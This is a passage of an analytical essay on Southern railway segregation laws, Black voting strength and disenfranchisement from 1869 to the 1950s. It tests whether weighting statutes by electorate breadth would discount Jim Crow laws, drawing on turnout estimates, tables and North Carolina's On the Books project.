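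### Florida, Mississippi and Texas

Florida's act of 1887 covered only first-class travel. Railways had to provide "respectable" Black passengers with separate first-class accommodation and stop white passengers from joining or insulting them there. Mississippi's 1888 law required equal but separate accommodation for all passengers, in different cars or on either side of a partition. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Mississippi law in 1890 against a claim that it burdened interstate commerce, and other states then copied the law.

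An 1889 Texas law allowed railways to separate passengers by race but did not require it, and set small fines for anyone who rode in the other race's coach. An 1891 act made separation compulsory, as Texapedia explains. Black legislators had been working on the issue for more than a decade. The Texas State Library and Archives' *The 1880s* describes a failed amendment of the late 1870s that would have made it illegal to refuse Black passengers first-class tickets, and another attempt in 1881 after a railway threw a Black woman off a train. In 1889, Representatives Mayes and Asberry tried to stop segregated cars but failed.

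### Louisiana's Separate Car Act

Louisiana's act of 1890 became the best known of these laws because Homer Plessy challenged it and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in Plessy v. Ferguson (1896). The text, reproduced in the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *The Louisiana Railway Accommodations Act*, required "equal but separate" coaches or compartments on every passenger train and required train officers to assign passengers to them by race. A passenger who insisted on the wrong coach, or an officer who insisted on assigning someone to the wrong one, faced a $25 fine or up to twenty days in jail. Company directors who refused to comply faced fines of $100 to $500. The act exempted streetcars and nurses looking after children of the other race.

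Sixteen Black members sat in the legislature that passed Louisiana's Separate Car Act in 1890, according to DocsTeach, the teaching site of the U.S. National Archives. Railway companies disliked such laws because they had to pay for the extra cars. Henry Demas, a Black state senator, spoke against the bill on 8 July. In his speech, reprinted in UL Press' *Plessy v. Ferguson*, he called it an undeserved stigma and the last indignity left to inflict. He also argued that it would force educated and wealthy Black passengers to ride with people "much inferior to them in life".

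Voters had chosen this legislature in 1888, when Black men still slightly outnumbered white men on Louisiana's rolls.

### Arkansas in 1891

Arkansas has the clearest voting record. White farmers were leaving the Democratic Party for new agrarian parties in the late 1880s, and Democratic leaders used segregation to win them back, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Separate Coach Law of 1891*. The party's convention endorsed segregation in 1890, and Senator John Tillman then modelled a bill on Mississippi's. The bill required separate coaches and waiting rooms, but it let railways shorter than 25 miles use a partition and exempted streetcars. Fear of losing an election pushed legislators to respond to voters, as the argument for learning values from statutes expects, but the voters they worried about were white.

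More than 600 people attended a protest meeting at a Black church in Little Rock on 19 January 1891. Eight days later, about 400 Black citizens and a few white ones met in the state House chamber. Joseph Booker, the president of Arkansas Baptist College, asked the legislature to require first- and second-class service open to anyone who could pay. George Bell, the only Black senator, said that Black passengers had shared coaches with everyone else for more than eighteen years without serious trouble. John Gray Lucas, a Black lawyer in the House, ridiculed the pretence that separate cars were for Black citizens' benefit and warned that many would leave the state, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

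The Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 2. Only Bell and one white member of the Union Labor Party voted against it. The Senate also voted to stop Black nurses from riding with the white people they worked for, a ban Tillman had opposed. The House vote was 72 to 12. Ten of the eleven Black members voted no, and the eleventh, the only Black Democrat, voted yes. The other two opponents were white Republicans from the mountains, so 71 of the 73 white members who voted were for the bill.

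The same legislature also changed the election law. The House debated the coach bill on 17 February and passed the election bill on 25 February by 64 votes to 25. The Senate passed it two days later by 25 to 6. Under the new secret ballot, an illiterate man could get help voting only from election judges, who first had to clear everyone else out of the polling place. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Election Law of 1891* estimates that Black turnout fell from 71 per cent of eligible voters in 1890 to 38 per cent in 1892, while white turnout fell from 75 to 67 per cent. By 1895 the legislature had no Black members.

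Historians disagree about whether Democrats intended this. Graves, in *A Question of Honor*, doubts that mass Black disenfranchisement was their main aim, because later in the session they argued over whether to concentrate Black Republicans in one congressional district, which they would have had little reason to do if they had expected those voters to stop voting. Whatever they intended, the legislature that passed the coach law was elected in 1890, when eligible Black and white men are estimated to have voted at almost the same rate.

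### How free were these elections?

Those turnout estimates do not mean that Arkansas elections were fair. In the 1888 governor's race, the Union Labor candidate officially lost to the Democrat by about 15,000 votes, but Graves thinks he may have won. The legislature agreed to investigate only if the candidate paid the whole cost. In Little Rock, burglars took six ballot boxes from mainly Republican districts, and the House later had to replace four Democrats with Republicans. An assassin killed John Clayton, a Republican candidate for Congress. Sheriffs supervised the polls even when they were candidates, and could appoint dozens of deputies to intimidate opponents.

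Conditions varied elsewhere. In Tennessee, prominent Democrats were still courting Black voters in the mid-1880s by promising to enforce the 1881 act. In Alabama, where nearly half the population was Black, voters elected no Black legislators after 1876. Mississippi segregated its trains in 1888, two years before the convention, but few Black Mississippians were still voting by then, so the electorate behind that law was much narrower than one would infer from its date.

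Black political representation varied within Louisiana. West Baton Rouge Parish's *Changing Civil Liberties for People of Color* quotes the Black politician Allain as saying that all seventeen Black members of the legislature at one time came from sugar-growing districts and none from cotton country. The page gives no year, but the pattern suggests that a Black man's registration had more effect in some parishes than in others.

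Johnson now seems to have overstated Black Southerners' weakness in writing that they had never been able to enforce their wishes at the polls, except briefly and in a limited way during Reconstruction. *Stolen Representation* (Olson 2026) compares roll calls, committee assignments and policymaking in Southern legislatures before and after disenfranchisement and finds large effects. The political scientist David Bateman reads the book as showing that Black constituencies kept real influence after Reconstruction and lost it as soon as disenfranchisement took hold. Tennessee's 31–29 vote on repeal fits this view, but even with such influence, Black members in another state had almost no white allies.

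### Laws passed after disenfranchisement

Most segregation law came later. Johnson's chronology lists about thirty more transport laws after the first cluster of railway laws, including amendments and laws from a few border states. Between 1902 and 1907, Louisiana, Arkansas, Mississippi, Tennessee, Florida, Virginia, North Carolina and Texas all extended segregation to streetcars, which the earlier acts had usually exempted. Other laws covered station waiting rooms, boats and meals at stations.

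Legislatures and city councils then extended segregation from transport to parks, libraries, toilets and drinking fountains. A 1915 South Carolina law barred textile mills from letting Black and white workers share a room, a staircase or a pay window. In 1930 Birmingham, Alabama, made it illegal for Black and white people to play dominoes or checkers together. Few Black citizens could vote for the people who made these rules. Most Jim Crow statutes came after Black voters were removed, as people commonly assume, but many of the laws that established the pattern came before.

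### Did the law create segregation or ratify it?

The historian C. Vann Woodward argued in *The Strange Career of Jim Crow* (1955) that race relations went through a period of experiment after the Civil War, and that segregation became rigid and widespread only around the turn of the century, with the wave of new laws. He wrote just after the Supreme Court had ruled against segregated schools in Brown v. Board of Education, and his argument offered hope that law could help bring people together again, since it had helped to separate them.

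Critics answered that segregation was largely in place soon after the war, or even before it, and that the statutes only ratified it. Howard Rabinowitz, who studied Southern cities, added that the usual alternative to segregation had been complete exclusion, so a separate facility could be better than none. Legal scholars pointed out that courts had approved separate but equal accommodation well before the railway statutes. Mack, reviewing the dispute, rejects the choice between law as the cause of segregation and law as its product, and describes people using legal rules and social customs against each other, often with results they had not wanted.

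Both sides have good evidence on railways. A New Orleans newspaper editorial of July 1890 supports Woodward. It said that a private rule already kept Black people out of white hotels, restaurants and theatres, and argued that the same rule "should prevail as to cars also", which makes sense only if Black and white passengers were still sharing cars. Bell's speech in Arkansas also supports Woodward. Evidence from Texas supports his critics. A railway there threw a Black state senator's wife off a moving train in 1871, and some companies provided separate coaches in the 1880s because the governor had asked them to.

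The disagreement narrows when class and sex are taken into account. Tennessee trains usually had a ladies' car, for respectable women and the men with them, and a smoking car for everyone else. Black and white passengers mixed freely in the smoking car. Conflict arose when middle-class Black women bought first-class tickets, although a Black nurse could sit in the ladies' car without objection. The compulsory laws of 1891 therefore changed travel for second-class passengers, but for many first-class Black passengers they wrote into law what conductors were already doing.

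This matters for any rule based only on statutes, such as franchise-breadth weighting. If Woodward was right, the statutes record a real change and their dates show roughly when it happened, so the rule at least uses the right evidence. But the laws would also have shaped what later white voters regarded as normal, so later statutes would partly reflect earlier ones. If the critics were right, the rule misses much of the segregation. Applied to Texas between 1871 and 1889, it would show no railway segregation. Giving the later statutes less weight would also leave the railways' own rules unchanged.

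Statutes from these years are also easy to misread. The title of Tennessee's 1881 act suggests a law against discrimination, but the act is known for compelling segregation. Chapter 130, which did more to permit exclusion, ordered no separation. Mack found that even Johnson's survey, still an essential guide to these statutes, paraphrases the Texas law of 1889 as if it had required segregation.

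## Would the weighting have discounted Jim Crow laws?

The weighting would have discounted only some Jim Crow laws, and it discounts them best when it counts votes cast. If it counted everyone the written law allowed to vote, it would have given segregation laws of the 1920s and 1950s more than twice the weight of a Reconstruction civil rights act.

The test uses six laws. Three are from Louisiana: the civil rights act of 1869, which banned racial discrimination on public transport; the Separate Car Act of 1890; and Act 579 of 1956, which banned sports and social events that mixed Black and white people. The others are Mississippi's constitution of 1890, a 1913 North Carolina law on separate toilets at work, and Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924, which banned white people from marrying almost anyone with non-white ancestry. The 1869 act is the approved law, and the other five should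 score clearly below it.

### Working out the scores

The denominator, $A$, is everyone aged 21 or over, including women. Where the figures cover only men of voting age, doubling them gives a fair estimate of all adults. The census totals and election returns below are rounded, and every score is to some degree an estimate.

Voters chose Louisiana's legislature of 1869 in April 1868. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana put the state's men of voting age in 1860 at 94,711 white and 92,502 Black, which implies about 374,000 adults. The war killed or displaced many people before 1868, so the scores could be off by two or three hundredths. Black men could vote by then, but General Philip Sheridan reported that nearly half of white men still could not, according to 64 Parishes. Counting half of the white men as eligible gives

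$$\text{formal breadth} = \frac{92{,}502 + 47{,}356}{374{,}426} \approx 0.37$$

The state's first registration report, in 1867, listed 84,527 Black and 45,189 white voters, which gives a registered breadth of 0.35. About 103,000 people voted for governor in April 1868, so effective breadth was about 0.28.

The legislature that passed the Separate Car Act was elected in April 1888. Louisiana then had about 250,000 men of voting age, and so about 500,000 adults. Its constitution forbade racial qualifications for voting, so formal breadth was about 0.50. The rolls held 254,807 names, which gives a registered breadth of 0.51. Because the rolls listed more names than there were eligible voters, they probably included men who had died, moved away or never existed.

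Officials reported about 189,000 votes for governor that April but only about 116,000 for president in November. Effective breadth is 0.38 on the April count and 0.23 on the November count. The April election chose the legislature, so its count is the right one to use in principle, but the fall of 73,000 votes in seven months suggests that officials had invented many of the April votes.

Mississippi elected its convention in July 1890 under a constitution that let nearly all men vote, so formal breadth was about 0.50. There is no usable figure for registered breadth, because the 190,000 Black registrants that some accounts report for 1890 is impossibly high. The Mississippi Secretary of State's *A Bicentennial History of Mississippi* gives turnout in 1888 as 43 per cent. If that is a share of men, halving it to include women gives an effective breadth of about 0.22.

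That figure is probably too high for the convention. The delegates were elected in midsummer with no statewide Republican slate, and the official returns were also unreliable. *Report of Dorothy O. Pratt, Ph.D* (2018), an expert report for a lawsuit over Mississippi's voting rules, quotes a delegate, J. B. Chrisman, who told the convention that the state had not had "a full vote and a fair count" since 1875. He admitted that white Mississippians had been stuffing ballot boxes and committing perjury.

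North Carolina's toilet law applied to employers in towns of 1,000 people or more. It required separate toilets by sex and race and set a $5 fine for any worker who deliberately used the wrong one, according to the text reproduced on Hugging Face's dataset page *On the Books*. About 244,000 people voted for president in November 1912, when the state also elected the legislature that passed the law. The state had about 1.01 million adults, so the law's effective breadth was 0.24.

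Formal breadth is harder to estimate because of the literacy test. North Carolina had about 357,000 white men and 147,000 Black men of voting age. If all the white men qualified, through literacy or the grandfather clause, and three in five Black men could read and write, about 445,000 men had the right to vote, or 0.44 of all adults. Registered breadth was between 0.24 and 0.44.

In November 1923, Virginia elected the legislature that passed the Racial Integrity Act. The nearest governor's race, in 1921, drew about 210,000 votes in a state with roughly 1.2 million adults, for an effective breadth of about 0.18. Women had gained the vote in 1920, so the written law now let anyone vote who could pay the poll tax and write out an application. If one adult in eight could not write, formal breadth was about 0.87. Counting everyone who had not paid the poll tax as legally barred would lower that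 figure, but formal breadth would then hardly differ from registered breadth.

In 1956, Louisiana had 161,410 registered Black voters, 15 per cent of the total, so the rolls held about 1,076,000 names. The state had about 1.7 million adults, so registered breadth was 0.63. The Democratic primary for governor that January, which settled the election, drew about 820,000 votes, so effective breadth was 0.48. If one adult in ten could not read well enough to qualify, formal breadth was about 0.90.

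| Enactment | Formal | Registered | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana civil rights act, 1869 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Louisiana Separate Car Act, 1890 | 0.50 | 0.51 (padded rolls) | 0.23 to 0.38 |
| Mississippi constitution, 1890 | 0.50 | no usable figure | 0.22 or less |
| North Carolina toilet law, 1913 | 0.44 (rough) | 0.24 to 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Virginia Racial Integrity Act, 1924 | 0.87 (rough) | at least 0.18 | 0.18 |
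| Louisiana Act 579, 1956 | 0.90 (rough) | 0.63 | 0.48 |

### The civil rights act against the segregation laws

On formal breadth, the civil rights act scores lowest of the six. An all-male electorate could reach only about 0.50, and Louisiana's fell short of that because many former Confederates could not vote. Even if all of them could have voted, the act would only have tied with the Separate Car Act and still scored far below Virginia's 1924 law.

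Effective breadth does reverse that order. The civil rights act scores 0.28 and the Racial Integrity Act 0.18, a gap that is probably larger than the errors in the estimates. The gap between the civil rights act and North Carolina's toilet law is only 0.04, which a modest error in either state's population could erase. The Separate Car Act could score above or below the civil rights act, depending on how many of the votes reported in April 1888 were real.

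Louisiana's law of 1956 is the weighting's clearest failure. It outscores the civil rights act on all three measures, although only about a third of the state's Black adults had registered, against about three-quarters of white adults. The choice of state matters, because Louisiana's rolls had the highest Black share in the southeastern region, according to the district court. Mississippi cast about 248,000 votes for president in 1956, equal to about 0.21 of its adult population, so a segregation law passed there in the same period would have scored less than half as high as Louisiana's.

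The choice of election matters even more. After winning the primary in January 1956, Earl Long had no opponent in the April general election, which drew only about 170,000 votes. Using the April figure would cut the effective breadth behind Act 579 from 0.48 to 0.10. The primary is the better choice because it decided who would govern. But a program that used general-election returns would get 0.10 and appear to have discounted the law correctly.

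Discrimination against a minority of the population also changes the scores very little. Keele, Cubbison and White (2021), in *Suppressing Black Votes*, found that Black registration fell by nearly 30 percentage points in the Louisiana parishes that used the understanding test. By the end of 1962, 8.6 per cent of Black adults in 21 such parishes were registered, compared with 66.1 per cent of white adults. Yet the parishes had lost only about 15,000 Black voters, which lowers the registered breadth of a state of 1.7 million adults by 0.009.

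Leaving women out of $A$ for the years before they could vote raises both laws' scores, but the segregation law still scores higher on formal and registered breadth. The civil rights act rises to 0.75 formal, 0.69 registered and 0.55 effective, and the Separate Car Act rises to 1.00 formal and 1.02 registered. If the official count of April 1888 is right, the Separate Car Act also scores higher on effective breadth, at 0.76.

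### What white women's votes did to the scores

Virginia cast about 152,000 votes for president in 1916 and about 231,000 in 1920, the first presidential election after the Nineteenth Amendment. The adult population grew only slightly, so effective breadth rose from about 0.13 to 0.19. White women account for most of the increase, because the poll tax and the registrars that kept Black men from voting also obstructed Black women. The Racial Integrity Act would have carried about two-thirds as much weight if Virginia had passed it in 1916 as it would have just after the 1920 election. On formal breadth, women's suffrage roughly doubled the weight of any Virginia law.

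The change was larger in North Carolina, where votes for president rose from about 290,000 in 1916 to about 539,000 in 1920. The state had about 1.2 million adults by 1920, so its effective breadth was about 0.45. A segregation law passed in 1921 would therefore have carried nearly twice the weight of the 1913 toilet law, and well over the weight of Louisiana's civil rights act, which was 0.28.

In the early 1920s, effective breadth was about 0.18 in Virginia and 0.45 in North Carolina. Both states kept most Black citizens from voting, and the difference came mainly from white voters. North Carolina had stopped requiring voters to pay a poll tax in 1920 and had a competitive Republican Party in its western counties. Virginia kept the requirement, and its Democrats rarely faced a serious challenge. The weighting would have discounted North Carolina's segregation laws less than Virginia's because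 more white people voted there.

Adding white women made the electorate more representative of white adults, but under a single fraction, that improvement also increases the weight given to laws about people who were still excluded.

### Laws that removed the voters

A legislature or convention that takes away the vote gets its authority from the electorate it is about to shrink. On formal breadth, Mississippi's constitution of 1890 scores 0.50, the same as any other law the state had passed since Black men gained the vote. Its suffrage rules then cut turnout to just under 19 per cent in 1892, according to the Mississippi Secretary of State, or under 0.10 of all adults. Ordinary laws passed after that election would have carried less than half the weight of the constitution that disenfranchised the voters.

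The weighting would have discounted Louisiana's new constitution but given a high score to the decision to hold the convention that wrote it. By January 1898, a month before the convention met, only about 87,000 names were left on the rolls in a state of some 620,000 adults, so the convention's registered breadth was about 0.14. But the legislature that called the convention was elected in 1896. In January 1897 the rolls still had 294,432 names, 44 per cent of them Black, which would give that legislature a registered breadth of about 0.47.

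A misdated voter count can also distort the weight. In its 1965 ruling on Louisiana's understanding test, the U.S. Supreme Court said about 44 per cent of the state's registered voters were Black when the constitution of 1898 took effect, but that percentage matches the count of January 1897. A researcher who relied on the Court's date would give the constitution a weight of about 0.47 instead of 0.14.

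A popular vote on disenfranchisement does not solve the problem either. County returns from thirteen referendums in Southern and border states show that proposals to restrict voting did best where the Black share of the population was highest. Fraud is the most plausible explanation, as it is for Alabama's 1901 constitution, so the official totals overstate support.

One possible repair is to score a suffrage law by the smaller of two electorates, the one that chose its makers and the one that existed after it took effect. Mississippi's constitution would then score under 0.10 on effective breadth. Laws that extended the vote would still be scored by the electorate that chose their makers, which seems fair. But the repair makes a law's weight depend partly on its effects, whereas the original idea was to measure who had a say in making it. It also would not change the scores of the railway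 segregation laws of 1887 to 1891, because they did not alter who could vote.

### Every law from one legislature gets the same weight

The weighting discounts every law a legislature passed, so the laws other than Jim Crow laws matter too. North Carolina has the best evidence, because librarians at the University of North Carolina (UNC) searched a century of its laws by machine. Their project, On the Books, began when a high school teacher asked for a list of the state's Jim Crow laws and nobody had one. The closest substitute was the lawyer Pauli Murray's 1951 collection of race laws from across the United States.

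The librarians gathered scanned volumes of every law the state passed from 1866 to 1967 and used software to turn the images into text. They split the text into chapters and sections so that each section could count as a separate law. Two scholars then read a large sample and marked each law as Jim Crow or not, according to UNC Libraries' *University Libraries project uses machine learning to identify racist language*. Hugging Face's *On the Books Training Set* has 1,785 labelled examples. A program learned from such examples which wording was typical of Jim Crow laws, then classified the rest.

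The project team distinguished three kinds of Jim Crow law, according to Library Journal's *UNC Libraries’ Machine Learning Project Analyzes State’s Jim Crow Laws*. Explicit laws ordered segregation in plain words. Implicit laws did not mention race, but their subject made their purpose clear. Extrinsic laws counted as Jim Crow laws because of how officials applied them or what resulted. The team trained its program only on explicit laws, so it would tend to miss a poll tax or a literacy test.

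UNC Libraries' *Project Outcomes* gives the program a false-positive rate of 19 per cent, mostly from laws that used words such as "white" in some other sense. An attorney reviewed every law the program flagged and removed these mistakes from the published list. There is no matching rate for laws the program missed. The software read about 84 per cent of words correctly, and its misreadings must have hidden some laws. The librarians think the list is probably incomplete.

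The number of laws found depends on the version. The first release, in August 2020, had just over 900. The Daily Tar Heel's *On the Books* (2022) reported nearly 2,000, and the current figure is 1,939. The search covered over 297,000 pieces of legislation, according to UNC Libraries' *The Laws in Context*. That makes the Jim Crow laws about 0.65 per cent of the total:

$$\frac{1{,}939}{297{,}000} \approx 0.0065$$

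If the weighting discounted every law North Carolina passed in that century, about 99.3 per cent of them would be laws in which the project found no explicit racial rule. The total comes from the earlier version, before the librarians corrected how the text was divided, but no plausible correction would change the result much. Even if the program had missed ten Jim Crow laws for every one on the list, about 93 per cent of the discounted laws would still not have been Jim Crow laws.

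A discount that began only after disenfranchisement would cover fewer laws. North Carolina's new suffrage rules took effect in 1902, so the legislature of 1903 was the first elected under them. If legislatures from 1903 onward passed a quarter of the 297,000 laws, the 1,048 Jim Crow laws from those years would be 1.4 per cent of the laws discounted. A quarter is probably too low for that many years, so the actual share is probably smaller.

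Some of the other laws were also connected to race, at least indirectly. UNC Libraries caution that once Black voters had lost the vote, race played some part in every law of the era. A tax or a road bill could burden Black residents without mentioning them. A defender of the weighting could reasonably argue that everything such a legislature passed deserves less trust. That argument is stronger for taxes and school funding than for a law against theft, which the excluded voters would probably have supported too.

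The uniform discount has another effect that is easier to overlook. Suppose a researcher wants to know what North Carolina's laws of 1913 suggest about some question, and gives each law a value $x_i$ for how far it points one way. If all $n$ laws have the same weight $w$, the weighted average is

$$\frac{\sum_i w x_i}{\sum_i w} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$$

When a researcher uses only the laws of one legislature, the weight cancels. The result is the same whether $w$ is 0.24 or 1, so the toilet law counts as much as it would have without weighting. The discount matters only when the researcher compares North Carolina's laws with those of another place or period.

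### When North Carolina passed its Jim Crow laws

Bruckner's *The Laws Visualized* lists the state's 1,939 Jim Crow laws by year, with 759 from before 1900 and 1,180 from 1900 onward. For the weighting, 1903 is a better dividing line than 1900, because in 1900 voters had not yet elected a legislature under the new suffrage rules. There are 891 laws (46 per cent) from before 1903 and 1,048 from 1903 onward. On formal breadth, nearly half of the laws would therefore have escaped any discount for the literacy test.

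The rate of new laws hardly changed at that point. The regular sessions of 1895, 1897, 1899 and 1901 averaged 108 Jim Crow laws each, and the next four averaged about 98. Disenfranchisement may still have affected segregation, since the list counts every section separately and a minor school-boundary act can count as much as a statewide rule.

Education accounts for 1,159 of the laws, about 60 per cent. UNC Libraries' *North Carolina Jim Crow Laws* includes a new school district "for the white race" in Madison County and the charter of a church university for white students in Greensboro. Both assumed segregation, but neither is much evidence of how strongly voters felt about it. Such acts followed from a school system that the state had already divided by race.

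The label also covers some laws that helped Black residents within that system. An 1897 school law, which is marked as Jim Crow in the training data on Hugging Face, required local committees to give white and Black schools terms of equal length as far as possible. An alliance of Republicans and Populists, elected with Black votes, controlled the legislature that year. The project lists 117 laws for 1897, and not all of them were attacks on Black citizens by a white electorate.

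Researchers who extend the method may define Jim Crow laws differently. *On the Books* (Henley, Bruckner and colleagues, 2023) describes partner projects in South Carolina and Virginia. The Virginia team included some laws with racially neutral wording in its training set, as UVA's *Defining the Scope* explains, so its total will not be directly comparable with North Carolina's.

The later laws on the list are a bigger problem for the weighting. Exactly 400 of North Carolina's Jim Crow laws date from 1921 or later, after women could vote. The 33 from the regular and extra sessions of 1921 all assumed or required racial separation. Each would carry an effective weight of about 0.45, so together they would count as about 15 laws at full weight.

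### Verdicts

The table compares each wave of laws with Louisiana's civil rights act, which scored 0.37, 0.35 and 0.28. "Yes" means the weighting would have discounted the laws relative to that act. For the Black Codes, the electorate could have been at most about 0.25 of Louisiana's adults, the share who were white men of voting age.

| Wave of laws | Formal | Registered | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
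| Black Codes, 1865–66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Railway laws, 1887–91 | No | No in Louisiana | Unclear in Louisiana; probably yes in Mississippi |
| Disenfranchising constitutions | No in Mississippi | Yes in Louisiana; unknown in Mississippi | Yes in Mississippi |
| Segregation laws, about 1903–20 | No in North Carolina | Unclear | Barely, in North Carolina |
| Segregation laws of the 1920s | No | Unknown in Virginia; no in North Carolina | Yes in Virginia; no in North Carolina |
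| Segregation laws of the 1950s | No in Louisiana | No in Louisiana | No in Louisiana; yes in Mississippi |

Formal breadth fails to discount the laws in every wave except the Black Codes, and after 1920 it ranks them in the wrong order. Registered breadth would discount Louisiana's constitution of 1898, but it depends on rolls that are often padded or missing, and by 1956 it favours Louisiana's segregation law by a wide margin. Effective breadth works best. Its clearest successes after Reconstruction are in Mississippi and Virginia, where poll taxes and weak opposition parties kept many white people from voting too.

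## Would a fuller electorate have refused the segregation laws?

A fuller electorate probably would have refused the segregation laws in South Carolina and Mississippi, because Black residents were the majority there. In most other Southern states, Black voters needed white allies to defeat a segregation law, and few white politicians opposed segregation. Kentucky and Maryland passed separate-coach laws while Black men were still voting.

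The proposal to give less weight to laws passed by a narrow electorate is based on the assumption that such laws are poor evidence of what a full electorate would have chosen. If a full electorate would have passed the same law, giving it less weight does not correct a mistake about what the majority wanted. Even then, the law would be poor evidence of what Black residents wanted.

### The arithmetic of majorities

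Suppose that every Black voter opposes a segregation law, and that Black and white adults vote at the same rate. If $b$ is the Black share of the vote, the share of white voters who must also oppose the law to stop it is

$$w = \frac{0.5 - b}{1 - b}$$

The table applies this to population shares from the 1890 census, as compiled in Gibson and Jung's (2002) *Historical Census Statistics on Population Totals by Race, 1790 to 1990*.

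| State | Black share of population, 1890 | White voters needed against the law |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 59.8% | none |
| Mississippi | 57.6% | none |
| Louisiana | 50.0% | almost none |
| Georgia | 46.7% | 6% |
| Alabama | 44.8% | 9% |
| Florida | 42.5% | 13% |
| Virginia | 38.4% | 19% |
| North Carolina | 34.7% | 23% |
| Arkansas | 27.4% | 31% |
| Tennessee | 24.4% | 34% |
| Texas | 21.8% | 36% |
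| Maryland | 20.7% | 37% |
| Kentucky | 14.4% | 42% |
| West Virginia | 4.3% | 48% |

Black voters in South Carolina and Mississippi could have blocked a law on their own. Louisiana was almost evenly split, with 798 more Black residents than white in a population of 1.1 million. In the other eight former Confederate states, a united white electorate would have won. But Black voters in Georgia would have needed only about one white voter in sixteen to join them to block a law, while those in Texas would have needed more than one in three.

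Black people's share of the population slightly overstates their voting strength. In Mississippi, for example, Black men made up about 55 per cent of men of voting age. Turnout matters more, and Black voters in South Carolina would have lost their majority if white turnout had been one and a half times Black turnout. Adding women changes the racial balance little, as long as women of both races vote at similar rates.

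The table also describes a referendum, whereas legislatures passed nearly all the segregation laws. A minority can elect its own members if it is concentrated in a few counties, but may elect nobody if it is spread evenly across a state. Legislators who owe their seats partly to Black voters can still vote against those voters' interests. Louisiana's legislature passed the Separate Car Act in 1890 even though it had sixteen Black members and Black men made up half of the state's registered voters.

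### Where Black voters were a majority

The best evidence of what a fuller electorate would have done comes from Reconstruction. In 1868, South Carolina and Louisiana banned separate public schools in their constitutions, the only Southern states in Johnson's chronology to do so. Louisiana dropped the ban in 1879. Neither state had a full electorate, because many former Confederates could not vote and other white men stayed at home. Still, a united Black vote could have approved South Carolina's constitution even if every white man in the state had voted against it. Mississippi also had a Black majority, but Johnson's chronology lists no such ban there, so a Black majority did not guarantee integrated schools.

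South Carolina later held a referendum on whether to call the convention that would restrict the vote. In November 1894, officials reported that the proposal had passed by 31,402 votes to 29,523, in a state of more than a million people. Gray and Jenkins (2024), in *Popular Support for Disenfranchisement in the United States*, quote a historian's judgement that a fair count would have defeated it, even without the thousands of men whom officials had kept from voting. The convention wrote the constitution of 1895, and the state passed a law segregating its trains three years later. The weighting's assumption looks right in South Carolina, since the full electorate would very likely have refused the convention, and probably the railway law too.

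### White allies

In states where Black voters were a large minority, they found white allies. Virginia's Readjusters, a party formed to refinance the state's debt, joined with Republicans and won both legislative chambers in 1879. Democrats drove the alliance from office by 1885 through violence and intimidation, according to Gray and Jenkins. In North Carolina, an alliance of Republicans and the Populists, a party of farmers and industrial workers, won the governorship and the legislature in 1896.

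North Carolina segregated its trains in 1899, just after Democrats had retaken the legislature. The timing suggests the alliance helped delay the law. But Democrats had also run the state for most of the two decades before the alliance without passing one, so Black and Populist votes cannot fully explain the delay.

Arkansas is a more discouraging case. The joint Union Labor and Republican candidate for governor won 44.5 per cent of the official vote in 1890. If Black men voted at the same rate as white men and all supported him, about 24 per cent of white voters did too. That is not far below the 31 per cent needed to defeat a segregation law. Yet the next year, only two of the 73 white House members who voted on the separate coach bill opposed it. Small farmers could vote with Black Republicans on debt and farm prices and still want separate railway cars, or at least not mind them enough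 to object.

### Border states where Black men kept the vote

The border states are a more direct test. Six of them had passed race laws broadly like the South's but had not disenfranchised Black voters when the question of railway segregation arose.

| State | Black share of population, 1890 | Law requiring separate railway cars |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 4.3% | none |
| Missouri | 5.6% | none |
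| Oklahoma (then two territories) | 8.4% | 1907 |
| Kentucky | 14.4% | 1892 |
| Delaware | 16.8% | none |
| Maryland | 20.7% | 1904 |

Kentucky is the clearest counterexample to the idea that Black suffrage would have prevented segregation. It had neither a poll tax nor a literacy test for voters, but in 1892 it required separate railroad coaches for Black and white passengers. In 1904 it banned colleges from teaching Black and white students together, a law aimed at Berea, a private college. Johnson found that Kentucky had much the same restrictive laws as South Carolina and Mississippi, although its Black share of the population was only about a fifth as large. The 1892 coach law would score about 0.50 on formal breadth, which is the maximum for an all-male electorate.

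West Virginia, by contrast, never required separate railway cars, though it required separate schools and banned interracial marriage. Black voters may have helped prevent such a law, since even a small group can decide a close election. But Black residents were only about 4 per cent of the population, so they can hardly have done it alone. Alternatively, the state may have had too few Black passengers for legislators to bother. Johnson thought railway segregation depended partly on such numbers, and noted that Oklahoma had to relax its rule on separate station waiting rooms because many small places had no Black residents.

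The Black share of the population does not explain the whole pattern, though. Oklahoma segregated its trains even though its Black population was small, while Delaware, where the share was twice as large, did not. Johnson gave almost as much weight to the attitudes settlers had brought from the North or the South. That explanation fits some of these cases, but the attitudes are hard to measure separately from the laws themselves.

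Kentucky, Maryland and Oklahoma show that a legislature could pass a segregation law without first disenfranchising Black voters. This is most informative about Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas, where Black voters were also a fairly small minority, and much less so about Mississippi. Six states, split evenly, cannot show how much Black suffrage lowered the chance of such a law, especially since they also differed in party competition, migration and railway traffic.

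### Maryland's three referendums

Maryland's voters refused three times to disenfranchise their Black neighbours. In 1903 the Democratic candidate for governor described the election as a contest for white superiority, according to WETA's *Will We Let the Ballot Be Taken From Us?* (2021). He won, and the legislature that came in with him passed the separate-coach law in 1904. In the same session it approved a constitutional amendment to restrict the vote, by 17 to 7 in the Senate and 64 to 27 in the House. Unlike the coach law, the amendment also needed the voters' approval.

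*The Dog That Did Not Bark* (Gray and Jenkins 2024) gives the results of that referendum and two more. The last column below is an estimate that assumes Black voters cast a fifth of the ballots, roughly their share of the electorate, and all voted no.

| Year | Proposed test for voters | For | Against | Share against | White voters against (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Literacy or understanding, with a grandfather clause | 70,227 | 104,286 | 59.8% | 50% |
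| 1909 | Literacy or $500 of property, with wider exemptions for white men | 89,801 | 106,512 | 54.3% | 43% |
| 1911 | $500 of property, for Black men only | 46,220 | 83,920 | 64.5% | 56% |

By these estimates, most white voters supported the 1909 amendment, and Black voters supplied the margin that defeated it. That remains true even if Black men cast only a tenth of the ballots. White voters were about evenly divided in 1905, and the 1911 amendment would have failed even without Black votes.

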